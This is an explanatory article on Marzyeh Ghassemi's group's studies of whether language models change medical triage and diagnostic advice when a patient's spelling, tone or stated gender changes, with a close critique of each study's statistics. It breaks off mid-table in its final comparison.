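# Marzyeh Ghassemi on language models in medicine and the effect of how patients write

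## Ghassemi's work and the earlier evidence that models react to wording

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how machine learning systems fail in health care, and which patients they fail. Her group also tests whether large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts with text, change their medical advice when a patient's spelling, tone or stated gender changes but the medical facts stay the same. Ghassemi studied computer science and electrical engineering at New Mexico State University and biomedical engineering at Oxford, then took a doctorate at MIT, where she is now an associate professor. Her group, Healthy ML, aims to develop machine learning for health that is "robust, private and fair". Her interest in fairness dates from her doctorate, when, according to Jarvis (2024) in *Improving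 health, one machine learning system at a time*, thesis committee member Leo Celi asked whether she had checked how well her prediction models worked for patients of different genders, insurance types and self-reported races. She checked and found gaps in performance between groups.

### How a patient's message becomes a model's answer

Patients in the United States increasingly write to their clinics, mostly through patient portals, the secure websites attached to their medical records. Patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, and office visits also rose, according to a JAMA study summarised in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Medical assistants or care coordinators typically read the messages first and route them to a physician. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, a study of messages from patients on Medicaid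 (public insurance for people with low incomes), adds that the backlog is worst at clinics serving poorer areas, which are often short of these staff. This workload has led to interest in having an LLM do some of the reading.

One job is triage, which means deciding how urgent a message is and who should deal with it. The software places the patient's message inside a prompt that also contains instructions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, for instance, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each message with an instruction to categorise it using one of their fixed labels. Developers can also train a smaller model on labelled examples. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that, on artificial portal messages, a small model trained to label urgency scored 0.81 out of 1,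 while a general model given only instructions scored 0.295.

The other job is drafting replies, which the clinician can send, edit or ignore. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, collected 23 studies of such drafts. In three live pilots, clinicians at first used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that in live pilots the drafts nearly always needed editing before clinicians sent them. Editing is an important safeguard because in one test on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Clinicians can recognize a bad draft when they open it. Triage has a weaker safeguard because a message with the wrong urgency label may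 sit in the queue.

Why would wording matter to either job? An LLM has no separate step that pulls out the medical facts and throws the rest away. It splits the whole prompt into tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. A misspelled symptom breaks into different tokens from a correctly spelled one, so the computation starts from a different input. Write *f* for the medical facts in a message, *s* for the manner of writing and *a* for the advice. The model gives a probability *P*(*a* | *f*, *s*). The advice is independent of wording only if

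*P*(*a* | *f*, *s*) = *P*(*a* | *f*, *s*′)

for any two manners of writing *s* and *s*′. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Training may bring a model close to it, or may do the reverse, since in the training text the way people write goes along with who they are and what they are writing about. There is also a nuisance for anyone who wants to test the equality: many systems pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different answers with no change of wording at all.

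A non-clinical cue is a feature of a message, such as a typo, an exclamation or a pronoun, that should not affect the medical decision in that case. Whether a feature counts depends on the case, since a patient's sex is irrelevant to a sprained wrist but relevant to lower abdominal pain. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) sorts such features into gender, style and format, but others are harder to classify. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a medical query included someone else's opinion in assertive language, and advises users to hedge. The opinion itself is a kind of information, but its confident phrasing is not evidence about the patient's body.

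### Race as a signal in ordinary text

In earlier work from the group, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained several models to recover patients' race from nurses' notes after deleting the words that name it. *Write It Like You See It*, with Ghassemi as last-listed author, drew on notes about roughly 58,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The researchers kept patients who described themselves as Black or White. From the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could stand in for race.

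The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York ones. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Random guessing gives 0.5.) Some of the clues were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma", which pointed to Black patients because they have those conditions more often. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, which is harder to excuse because nurses ought to record such signs on any skin. The phrase "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White ones. In one example, adding a remark that the family was "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to White. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73, so deleting a longer list of words would not have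 solved the problem.

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who named the right race 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers concluded that human overseers could not tell if a model were relying on race. That may well be right, but the comparison between physicians and models was uneven. The best models had every note from a patient's stay. The researchers had also picked the ten notes so that the model was right on four, wrong on four and undecided on two, so its accuracy on this set was close to chance too.

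To see how detecting race could lead to treating people differently, the researchers ran a simulation on the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition, then made up treatment decisions that favoured White patients. In the mildest version, 80% of the White patients with the condition received treatment, compared with 70% of the Black patients. A simple statistical model trained on these decisions, with only the redacted notes and the condition as inputs, recommended treatment about 3 percentage points less often for Black patients. When the gap in the training data was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the simulation shows how past prejudice can carry over into new recommendations even when race is redacted, but not how often this happens in hospitals.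 The model used word counts and was far simpler than an LLM, and its input was nurses' notes rather than patients' own portal messages.

GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in many early hospital pilots, could infer race from people's writing without special training. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) gave it a couple of worked examples and asked it to predict the ethnicity, age and gender of people who had posted about their mental health on Reddit. A co-author labelled 100 posts by hand, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and agreed with GPT-4 on race 94% of the time. Ghassemi is again the last-listed author, and Saadia Gabriel did the research as a postdoc in her group, according to MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race*.

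The researchers tested whether GPT-4's replies showed less empathy to some posters than to others. They scored three components of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong): warmth towards the poster, understanding of the poster's feelings, and interest in finding out more. Language models trained as classifiers did the scoring for every comparison by race. Two clinical psychologists separately rated replies to 50 posts without knowing who or what had written each reply. They gave GPT-4 higher marks than Reddit users for warmth, and its replies were 48% better at encouraging positive change. But the researchers had masked the posters' demographic details, so the psychologists' ratings are not evidence for or against a racial gap.

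The researchers signalled race in two different ways, with different results. In a rewriting experiment, they took 11 posts from which GPT-4 could infer nothing about the writer and added either an explicit cue ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or an implicit one (a mention of "wearing my natural hair"). The cues barely changed the empathy of GPT-4's replies, which averaged between 0.47 and 0.55 across all combinations of race, gender and type of cue, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Replies by paid online workers to the same posts varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54, compared with 0.42 for the unaltered posts.

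The gaps appeared in an audit of real posts, which the researchers sorted by the race GPT-4 inferred for each poster. There were 253 posts classed as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as White and 520 as unknown. Empathy was 2–15% lower in GPT-4's replies to Black posters and 5–17% lower in its replies to Asian posters than in its replies to White posters or those of unknown race, depending on its instructions. (The abstract gives 2–13% for Black posters.) These widely reported figures are the weakest evidence about wording, because real posts by different people differ in subject, length and severity as well as in hints of race. Human replies on Reddit had a similar gap, with average empathy scores of 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White ones. The rewriting experiment comes much closer to testing non-clinical cues because it kept the content the same. It found little effect, though 11 posts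 is a small sample. In her summary for MIT News, Ghassemi distinguished the two findings, saying that the models were generally less affected by such cues than people were, but "do not provide equitable mental health responses across inferred patient subgroups."

Gabriel and colleagues also tried a remedy. When they told GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the differences had disappeared, because the comparison included only 47 White posts. The same instruction worked less reliably on two other models. OpenAI has long since replaced the GPT-4 version they used, which dates from June 2023, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of any gap in a current model.

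### Grammar as a possible mechanism

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose one way that wording could affect a model's answer in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a study of general language tasks. Ghassemi was the senior author, as Zewe notes in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic and then answer based on the pattern. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries often take that form in the training text, the form alone may lead the model to answer with a country. They gave a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning, and it still answered "France".

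To study this in a controlled setting, they further trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact always appeared in the same sentence pattern. They then tested the models on altered sentences that either kept the fact's usual pattern or used the pattern of another kind of fact, for example by asking about a country in the sentence form used for genres. The table shows the share of correct answers for the largest model and illustrates each kind of change with the Paris question.

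| Change to the sentence | Illustration | Own pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

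The model gave almost as many correct answers when key words were replaced with their opposites, but it lost more than half of them when the question used the grammar of another topic. The famous nonsense question is not typical, because the model mostly failed, as it should, when the words were random.

The evidence on models already in use is less secure. When judging whether a short text was positive or negative, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 0.69 for patterns counted as familiar and 0.36 for the others. But the researchers did not know which patterns were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had originally answered correctly with it. Some of the drop follows from that sorting, whatever caused the original errors. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that OpenAI had trained the model on the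 dataset. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

In medicine, the hypothesis would be that a model associates formal grammar with cases needing treatment, because textbook cases and exam questions are written formally and their answers are often a test or a treatment. The model might then recommend less care when a worried patient typing on a phone describes the same symptoms in fragments. Shaib and colleagues did not test this. The mechanism also could not explain every effect of a non-clinical cue. Changing "he" to "she" leaves the grammatical pattern unchanged, so if a model's advice changes with the pronoun, the cause has to be what the model has learned about men and women.

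## The 2025 experiment on how patients write

Abinitha Gourabathina, an MIT graduate student, was swapping gender cues in patient notes when she noticed that formatting errors such as extra white space also changed the models' answers, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. She then built a systematic test with Walter Gerych, Eileen Pan and Ghassemi, which became the group's main experiment on wording. They published it as *The Medium is the Message* in June 2025 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. They altered non-clinical cues in patients' messages in nine ways and counted how often the advice changed. They call each alteration a perturbation and the original text the baseline.

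### The messages and the nine perturbations

The triage part of the experiment used two sets of messages. The first, OncQA, consists of 100 cancer cases that GPT-4 generated, each with a short medical record and a patient's question. The researchers dropped cases in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, and kept 61. The second set was 175 health questions from Reddit, of which 147 remained after the same filter. That makes 208 in total, though the paper elsewhere gives the total as 225. The Reddit posts are longer and messier. In one, a 21-year-old woman describes a seizure and a migraine, and adds that her parents and a nurse practitioner don't believe her.

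One OncQA patient is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who started two immunotherapy drugs a month earlier. Her message begins, "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days," and she asks whether the rash is a side effect. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, made four of the alterations, and find-and-replace rules made the other five.

| Perturbation | Recipe | Effect on the melanoma case |
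|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped | Llama-3-8B switches the gender markers | "She is on" becomes "He is on" in the record |
| Gender-removed | Llama-3-8B takes out the gender markers | "She is on" becomes "They are on" |
| Uncertain | Llama-3-8B adds hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" | "I think I've developed a rash" |
| Colorful | Llama-3-8B adds exclamations and words such as "really" | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" |
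| Exclamation | Exclamation marks replace full stops | "over the past few days!" |
| Typo | Wrong or extra letters at 3% of positions, chosen at random | "over the pastV feWw days" |
| Whitespace | One to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | Gaps appear inside words |
| Lowercase | All capitals become small letters | "i've developed a rash" |
| Uppercase | All letters become capitals | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

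The researchers chose these changes to represent six groups of patients. Swapping the gender represents women, and removing it represents non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns. Hedging represents people with health anxiety, and colorful language represents people with a dramatic manner. Typos and stray spaces represent people with limited English or little technical skill, and also imitate formatting errors that software might introduce.

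Some of these changes represent real patients better than others. A person with limited English is more likely to choose the wrong tense or preposition than to type "feWw". The gender swap changes women to men as well as men to women, so an average over all the swaps can't show whether women get worse advice. "I think I've developed a rash" is also a slightly weaker report of a symptom than the original. The changes also differ in size, with the colorful version lengthening the average OncQA text by about 15% and the uncertain version by 6%.

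### How the researchers scored the replies

The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. The prompt told the model that it was an oncologist or a primary care physician. It was to recommend treatment if the information was sufficient, and otherwise to ask for what was missing. Each model answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.)

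Llama-3-8B then read each reply and extracted answers to three yes-or-no triage questions:

- MANAGE: should the patient manage the problem at home?
- VISIT: should the patient come in to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- RESOURCE: should the patient get a test, a scan, a specialist referral or some other medical resource?

In this experiment, the answers to these questions came from the models' free-text replies. MIT News described the models as answering the questions directly, which was the procedure in the group's follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*. The extraction step had to produce a yes or a no even if a reply asked for more information or told the patient to come in only if the rash spread. Llama-3-8B wrote some of the perturbations, labelled all the replies and was also one of the models tested. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found them accurate,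 which is reassuring about careless labelling but less so about replies that contained no clear answer.

Three rates summarise the answers. Let *bᵢ* be the answer to the baseline text of case *i*, *pᵢ* the answer to the perturbed text, and *vᵢ* the reference label, which is the clinicians' answer. "More care" means "no" for MANAGE and "yes" for the other two questions. Of the *n* cases, *m* have a reference label. **1**[·] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

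Treatment shift rate = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*pᵢ* ≠ *bᵢ*]

Reduced care rate = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*bᵢ* = more care, *pᵢ* = less care]

Reduced care errors rate = (1/*m*) Σ **1**[*bᵢ* = more care, *pᵢ* = less care, *vᵢ* = more care]

The first rate counts every changed answer, the second counts only reductions in care, and the third counts only those reductions that clinicians would call mistakes. Gourabathina and colleagues had reference labels for 80% of OncQA and 60% of the Reddit set, so the third rate is based on fewer cases than the other two.

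None of these rates means much by itself, because some answers change by chance. The researchers therefore measured each rate between repeated answers to the baseline text, and subtracted it. Here is an invented example with 100 messages and the MANAGE question:

| | Changes towards less care | Changes towards more care | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message, asked again | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Message with typos | 10 | 7 | 17 |
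| Difference | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Without the subtraction, typos would seem to change 17 answers, although 10 would have changed anyway. After the subtraction, the reported shift would be 7 points and the reduced care figure would be 5. Ten answers would change to advice to stay at home and seven would change the other way, so only three more patients in total would get that advice.

The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, where the same text should always produce the same answer. They report that 24% of answers changed on average after a perturbation. But the table for this check also lists 24% for the unaltered text, while the accompanying explanation gives that figure as zero, so it is hard to conclude anything from the check.

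### How often the advice changed, and in which direction

The next table gives the main results in percentage points above plain re-sampling, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages.

| Perturbation | MANAGE: any change | MANAGE: less care | MANAGE: less care, wrongly | VISIT: any change | VISIT: less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
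| Gender-removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Colorful | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Exclamation | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Typo | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Uppercase | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average, as published | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

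Every perturbation changed significantly more MANAGE answers than re-sampling did. Colorful language had the largest effect on MANAGE by all three measures. Typos changed about as many answers as the average perturbation, but their shift towards less care was not significant. RESOURCE answers changed less. On average, perturbations changed 3.2 points more of them than re-sampling did, and 1.0 of those points went towards less care. The published averages differ from the plain means of the nine rows, which for MANAGE would be 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6, and the paper does not explain why.

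In the VISIT columns, the figure for changes towards less care is larger than the figure for all changes. This is possible because both figures are differences from re-sampling. Suppose re-sampling moves five answers in each direction, while a perturbation moves nine towards less care and three towards more. The total rises by two, from 10 to 12, but changes towards less care rise by four. Similarly, the models switched from "no visit" to "visit" less often after a perturbation than they did by chance.

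The press coverage mixed up the first two measures. MIT News reported "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine kinds of altered message, and Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* repeated the claim. In the paper, "7-9%" is a loose summary of how many more MANAGE answers changed in *either* direction, with individual figures from 5.4 to 12.9. The average for changes towards self-management is 4.6.

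Even the 4.6-point figure overstates how many more patients would get advice to stay at home, because other answers changed towards more care. Subtracting 4.6 from the total change of 7.3 points leaves 2.8 points of extra changes in that direction. If re-sampling moves answers equally in both directions, as it should on average, the net rise in self-management advice is about 2 points. Using the plain means of the nine rows, it is about zero. For typos and uncertain language, the net change is towards *more* care. The VISIT results are better evidence that altered messages lead to less care. The same arithmetic gives 4 to 5 points fewer recommendations to come in, and the net change is in the same direction for all nine perturbations.

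Gourabathina and colleagues are more cautious than the coverage was about the direction of the effect. They write that their results reflect general brittleness "rather than consistent or directional effects of specific perturbations". They also found that overall triage accuracy did not change, which can happen because some changed answers corrected earlier mistakes. The reduced care errors still matter, because a patient wrongly advised to stay at home is not helped when another patient's answer improves. But they are errors in one direction only, so they cannot show that the models became worse at triage overall. They also don't show that models generally recommend too little care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did and were more sensitive to gender and tone.

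### Would any rewording have done the same?

Subtracting the effect of re-sampling accounts for randomness in the model's output, but not for the possibility that the model reacts to any change in its input, including a neutral paraphrase. If it does, a change in its output after a gender swap may have little to do with gender.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 100 messages from the follow-up dataset, using two newer Llama models. For every perturbed message, they made a paraphrase that changed about the same share of tokens. The size of the edit mattered because the smaller model changed 6% of its MANAGE answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens and 14% when it altered 60%. In 14 of the 24 combinations of perturbation, question and model, the perturbation had a larger effect than re-sampling, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished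 from the effects of paraphrasing. Gender swaps had no detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing, but colorful language did on the smaller model.

This is a serious problem for the 2025 experiment, which had no paraphrase control. The large effect of colorful language could come partly from the larger edit. However, 100 messages may be too few to detect a small effect, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can subtly change the medical content, which would make their test too strict. They also did not test most of the models used in the original experiment.

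A model that changes its triage advice after a harmless paraphrase is still unreliable, and the 2025 results are good evidence that the four models in the study are unreliable in this way. Showing that a model treats particular groups unfairly requires further evidence that the way those groups write either changes the advice more than ordinary rewording does or pushes it in a worse direction.

### Gender, stated and guessed

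The researchers looked for such a difference by comparing the results for male and female patients. On VISIT, the answers for women changed more often under most perturbations, and more often changed wrongly from "visit" to "no visit". On MANAGE, the answers for men were less stable in several conditions, including the baseline, but a larger share of women were wrongly advised to manage at home.

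Models made about 7% more errors for female patients, the best-known figure from this part. MIT News gave it as a general result, but in the paper it is an example from one perturbation, added white space. The figure also compares different people, as does Gabriel and colleagues' audit of real posts. If more of the women's cases are borderline, the model's answers will change more often for women even if gender itself has no effect. A cleaner test would change only the patient's gender in the same cases and report male-to-female swaps separately from female-to-male swaps.

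Gourabathina and colleagues then studied model-inferred gender, which is the gender a model guesses from text with the explicit markers removed. They asked each model to answer either "male" or "female". Llama-3-8B did best, with only 55% correct, and two of the other models guessed "male" too often. In the earlier study of nurses' notes, by contrast, models could often recover a patient's race.

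Yet the advice also differed by the gender a model guessed, in a pattern similar to the one for stated gender. The researchers conclude that a model's perception of a patient is key to understanding its biases. They may be right, but the seriousness of a case could also have influenced the guess. On OncQA, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed to be female. It may have given less urgent advice because it guessed that the patient was a woman, or it may have guessed "male" when a case sounded serious. If the second explanation is right, the gap in advice would partly reflect real differences in severity. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the guess while keeping the illness the same.

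### Diagnosis in conversation

The last part of the experiment tested diagnosis. The researchers started with 2,000 cases, 1,800 from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and the rest from dermatology. They removed cases in which gender mattered, which left 1,333. They also left out the uncertain and colorful perturbations, because clinicians had written these cases and there was no patient's voice to alter. Each case appeared in four formats: the written description, a single question and answer, a longer conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and a summary of that conversation. GPT-4 played both roles in the conversations. It also extracted the final diagnosis from the models' answers to compare with the clinicians' diagnosis.

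Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points for written descriptions, 6.9 for single exchanges, 7.6 for longer conversations and 7.2 for summaries. All seven perturbations lowered accuracy in all four formats, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. Random variation is a poor explanation, because re-sampling should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong.

Accuracy fell by practically the same amount for a written description as for a long conversation, so the table does not support the claim in the paper's discussion, repeated by MIT News, that conversation amplifies the problem. In triage, by contrast, overall accuracy held steady. The researchers also found that gaps in diagnostic accuracy between men and women, if present in the baseline, tended to persist after most perturbations. Swapping or removing gender narrowed some of these gaps but lowered accuracy by more than 7 points.

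Putting a case in lowercase lowered a model's accuracy by 6 to 8 points, which is surprising because every word stays the same. Memorisation might explain some of the drop. Most of the cases come from MedQA, a public collection of exam questions, so the models may have seen them in training, and altered text would be harder to match to a remembered answer. A new message from a patient has no remembered answer, so the drop for real patients could be smaller.

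## Comparisons between language models and clinicians

The 2025 experiment showed that rewording a patient's message can change a model's advice, but it did not show whether a clinician would give the same advice for both versions. Without that comparison, a changed answer is hard to interpret, because the rewording may have altered the medical facts and clinicians may also react to tone.

A case from *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the follow-up that Ghassemi's group released in June 2025, illustrates the first problem. In the original message, a 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out when she got up, and asks what she can do to feel better. The colorful version also asks whether she should be heading to the emergency room. The uncertain version suggests low blood pressure as a cause and drinking some water as a remedy. A careful doctor might well answer the three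 messages differently. The tone rewrites in this dataset were on average 45–62% longer than the originals, making them much heavier edits than those in the 2025 experiment.

Software can screen out some rewrites that change the meaning, but simple similarity scores are poor at it. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. They kept a rewrite only if a model trained to judge logical implication found that each version implied the other. This test is strict for changes of tone, since "I think I have a rash" does not imply that there is a rash. Ghassemi's group instead gave the different versions to people with medical training and compared their advice.

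### Medical students and four models

MedPerturb contains 800 texts. One hundred patient messages, half about cancer and half from Reddit, appear in five versions (original, gender-swapped, gender-removed, uncertain and colorful). Another hundred cases, from exam questions and dermatology, appear as a written description, a conversation between two AI agents, and an AI summary of that conversation. Thirty-six US medical students answered the three triage questions (MANAGE, VISIT and RESOURCE). Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers call the students clinicians, although about 31% were in their first two years of medical school. The researchers tested the same four models as in the 2025 experiment, but now asked them each question directly and told them to answer yes or no.

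On average, the students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. Most of the models almost never recommended it and nearly always recommended a test, referral or other resource.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The students saw worked examples, including one of a cancer patient with joint pain who should manage at home for now and book a visit, and a note explaining that the two answers are compatible. The models' prompt had neither. A model that interpreted "self-manage at home" as "instead of seeing anyone" would answer no for that patient, even if its advice would otherwise match the students'.

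To compare stability, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original text helps to predict the answer to the rewritten one. Let *t* be the first answer and *t*′ the second. Then

*I* = Σ *P*(*t* = *a*, *t*′ = *b*) log₂ [ *P*(*t* = *a*, *t*′ = *b*) / (*P*(*t* = *a*) *P*(*t*′ = *b*)) ]

where the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. If the two answers are unrelated, *I* is 0. If someone says yes to half the cases and never changes an answer, *I* is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every question and rewrite. The researchers concluded that gender and tone influence models more than they influence people.

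That conclusion is not secure, because mutual information also depends on how often a reader says yes. Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| Reader | "Yes" to the original | Answers changed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 50 | 20 (10 each way) | 0.28 bits |
| Model A | 2 | 2 (1 each way) | 0.04 bits |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Model B never changes its answer and gets the lowest possible score. The real models almost never answered yes to MANAGE and almost always answered yes to RESOURCE, so they would have scored low on those questions however stable their answers were. The share of changed answers would have been easier to interpret, but the researchers reported it for conversations and summaries and not for gender and tone.

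The students also seem to have reacted to tone. Their majority answer about self-management matched the models' in 38% of cases on the original cancer messages and 94% on the colorful versions. Most of the models already answered no nearly every time, so most of the change must have come from the students, who withdrew self-management advice when the patient sounded alarmed or mentioned the emergency room. Medical Economics had reported that style and tone did not affect human physicians, citing follow-up work then under review. If that work was MedPerturb, it included no physicians, and its data suggest that colorful language did affect the students' answers.

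Format had a large effect on the students but little on the models. When students read AI summaries instead of the original descriptions, their self-management recommendations rose by more than 30% and their resource recommendations fell by 20%. The researchers suggest that the summaries may have hidden or left out important details, or that models may be better than people at reading AI-written text. One summary, of a rash case, omits the patient's age and sex and adds that the patient has no known allergies, which the original does not mention. If changes like these explain the students' answers, the students were responding sensibly to worse information, and the models' stability is not an advantage.

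### Ten physicians and five models

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), Gourabathina and colleagues replaced the students with ten physicians who averaged 12 years' experience. The researchers produced 6,232 scenarios, or versions of a case, from 1,954 cases. Three physicians read each of 2,454 scenarios, and their majority answer to the original text became the reference label. GPT-4o wrote the perturbations under tighter instructions, adding at most one or two words of emphasis or hedging to a sentence, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" The five models answered each scenario three times, and the researchers counted the majority answer.

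On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the label 91.7% of the time and the physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time. The physicians' score is inflated because each of them cast one of the three votes that set the label, so they would have scored 75% even if all three had voted by tossing coins.

GPT-4o scored 10.1 points lower under colorful tone. The physicians' scores were also 6 to 8 points lower than at baseline, but that comparison mixes different cases, because only the Reddit and cancer messages have tone versions. The middle columns of the next table avoid this problem by using the published averages for those two sets. The last column covers all four rewrites, but only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

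| | Accuracy on originals (%) | Colorful, Reddit (points) | Colorful, cancer (points) | Unchanged physician majority (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | −5.0 | −4.9 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −10.1 | −10.3 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −14.4 | −19.6 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −12.0 | −16.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −5.3 | +1.6 | −1.3 |

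Colorful tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy about twice as much as the physicians', while Llama's accuracy fell about as much as theirs. MedGemma, a medical model, had the lowest starting accuracy, but its accuracy varied less than that of most models.

Even the physicians' 5-point drop in accuracy may have little to do with tone. Physicians who read an original text helped set its label, whereas those who read a rewrite were scored against a label set mostly by other physicians. Their accuracy would probably have dropped somewhat even if the text had stayed the same. Consistent with this, they lost 4.4 points on the Reddit messages after a gender swap, nearly as much as after the colorful rewrite. A second panel reading the original texts would have directly measured the drop caused by the labeling.

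The last column addresses the concern that a rewrite changed the medical meaning. The researchers dropped every case in which the physician majority answered the rewrite differently, which removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. This selection makes the physicians look stable, so their +0.8 is not evidence that tone doesn't affect them. The column is more informative about the models, which still lost accuracy on cases where the physician majority's answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's average loss was modest, but with uncertain language its accuracy on VISIT fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. Like the 2025 experiment, the study had no paraphrase control.

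Gourabathina and colleagues also separated the gender swaps by direction, which the 2025 experiment did not do. Most gaps between patients who were originally female and those who were originally male were not significant. The main exception was MedGemma, which was 8.5 points less accurate on VISIT for the originally female patients. The researchers describe this as a female disadvantage, but MedGemma was still 5.5 points less accurate for the same patients after the swap, when they appeared as men. Because the gap remained when the stated gender changed, it probably has more to do with the cases than with gender.

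### Too little care or too much?

The 2025 experiment drew attention to patients who lose care when their message changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* found a different problem, overburden, which means recommending care that the physicians judged unnecessary. Most of the models did this more often than the physicians, and often did it even more after a message was rewritten. Qwen was an exception on MANAGE, where it overburdened patients less than several other models but, under some rewrites, missed more of the care they needed. DeepSeek often had high rates of both errors on VISIT and RESOURCE.

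The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the direction of the result.

| | 2025 experiment | MedPerturb | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Free-text reply, from which another model extracts yes or no | One yes-or-no question at a time | Three yes-or-no questions at once |
| Models | GPT-4, two Llama-3 models, Palmyra-Med | The same four | GPT-4o and four open models |
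| Human answers | Clinicians' labels for some cases | Medical students' answers, not treated as correct | Majority of three physicians |
| Main measure | Changes from the model's own baseline | Frequency of each recommendation, mutual information | Accuracy, missed care and overburden |

Asking the models all three questions at once instead of separately was enough to change 11% to 21% of their answers in MedPerturb, depending on the model and question, even at temperature 0.

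But the findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the 2025 experiment compared each model with itself, while overburden compares a model with physicians. In an invented example, 100 patients write in and 70 of them need a visit. The model usually recommends care, and it advises 90 of them to come in before someone rewrites the messages.

| | Need a visit (70) | Do not need one (30) |
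|---|---|---|
| Advised to come in, original message | 69 | 21 |
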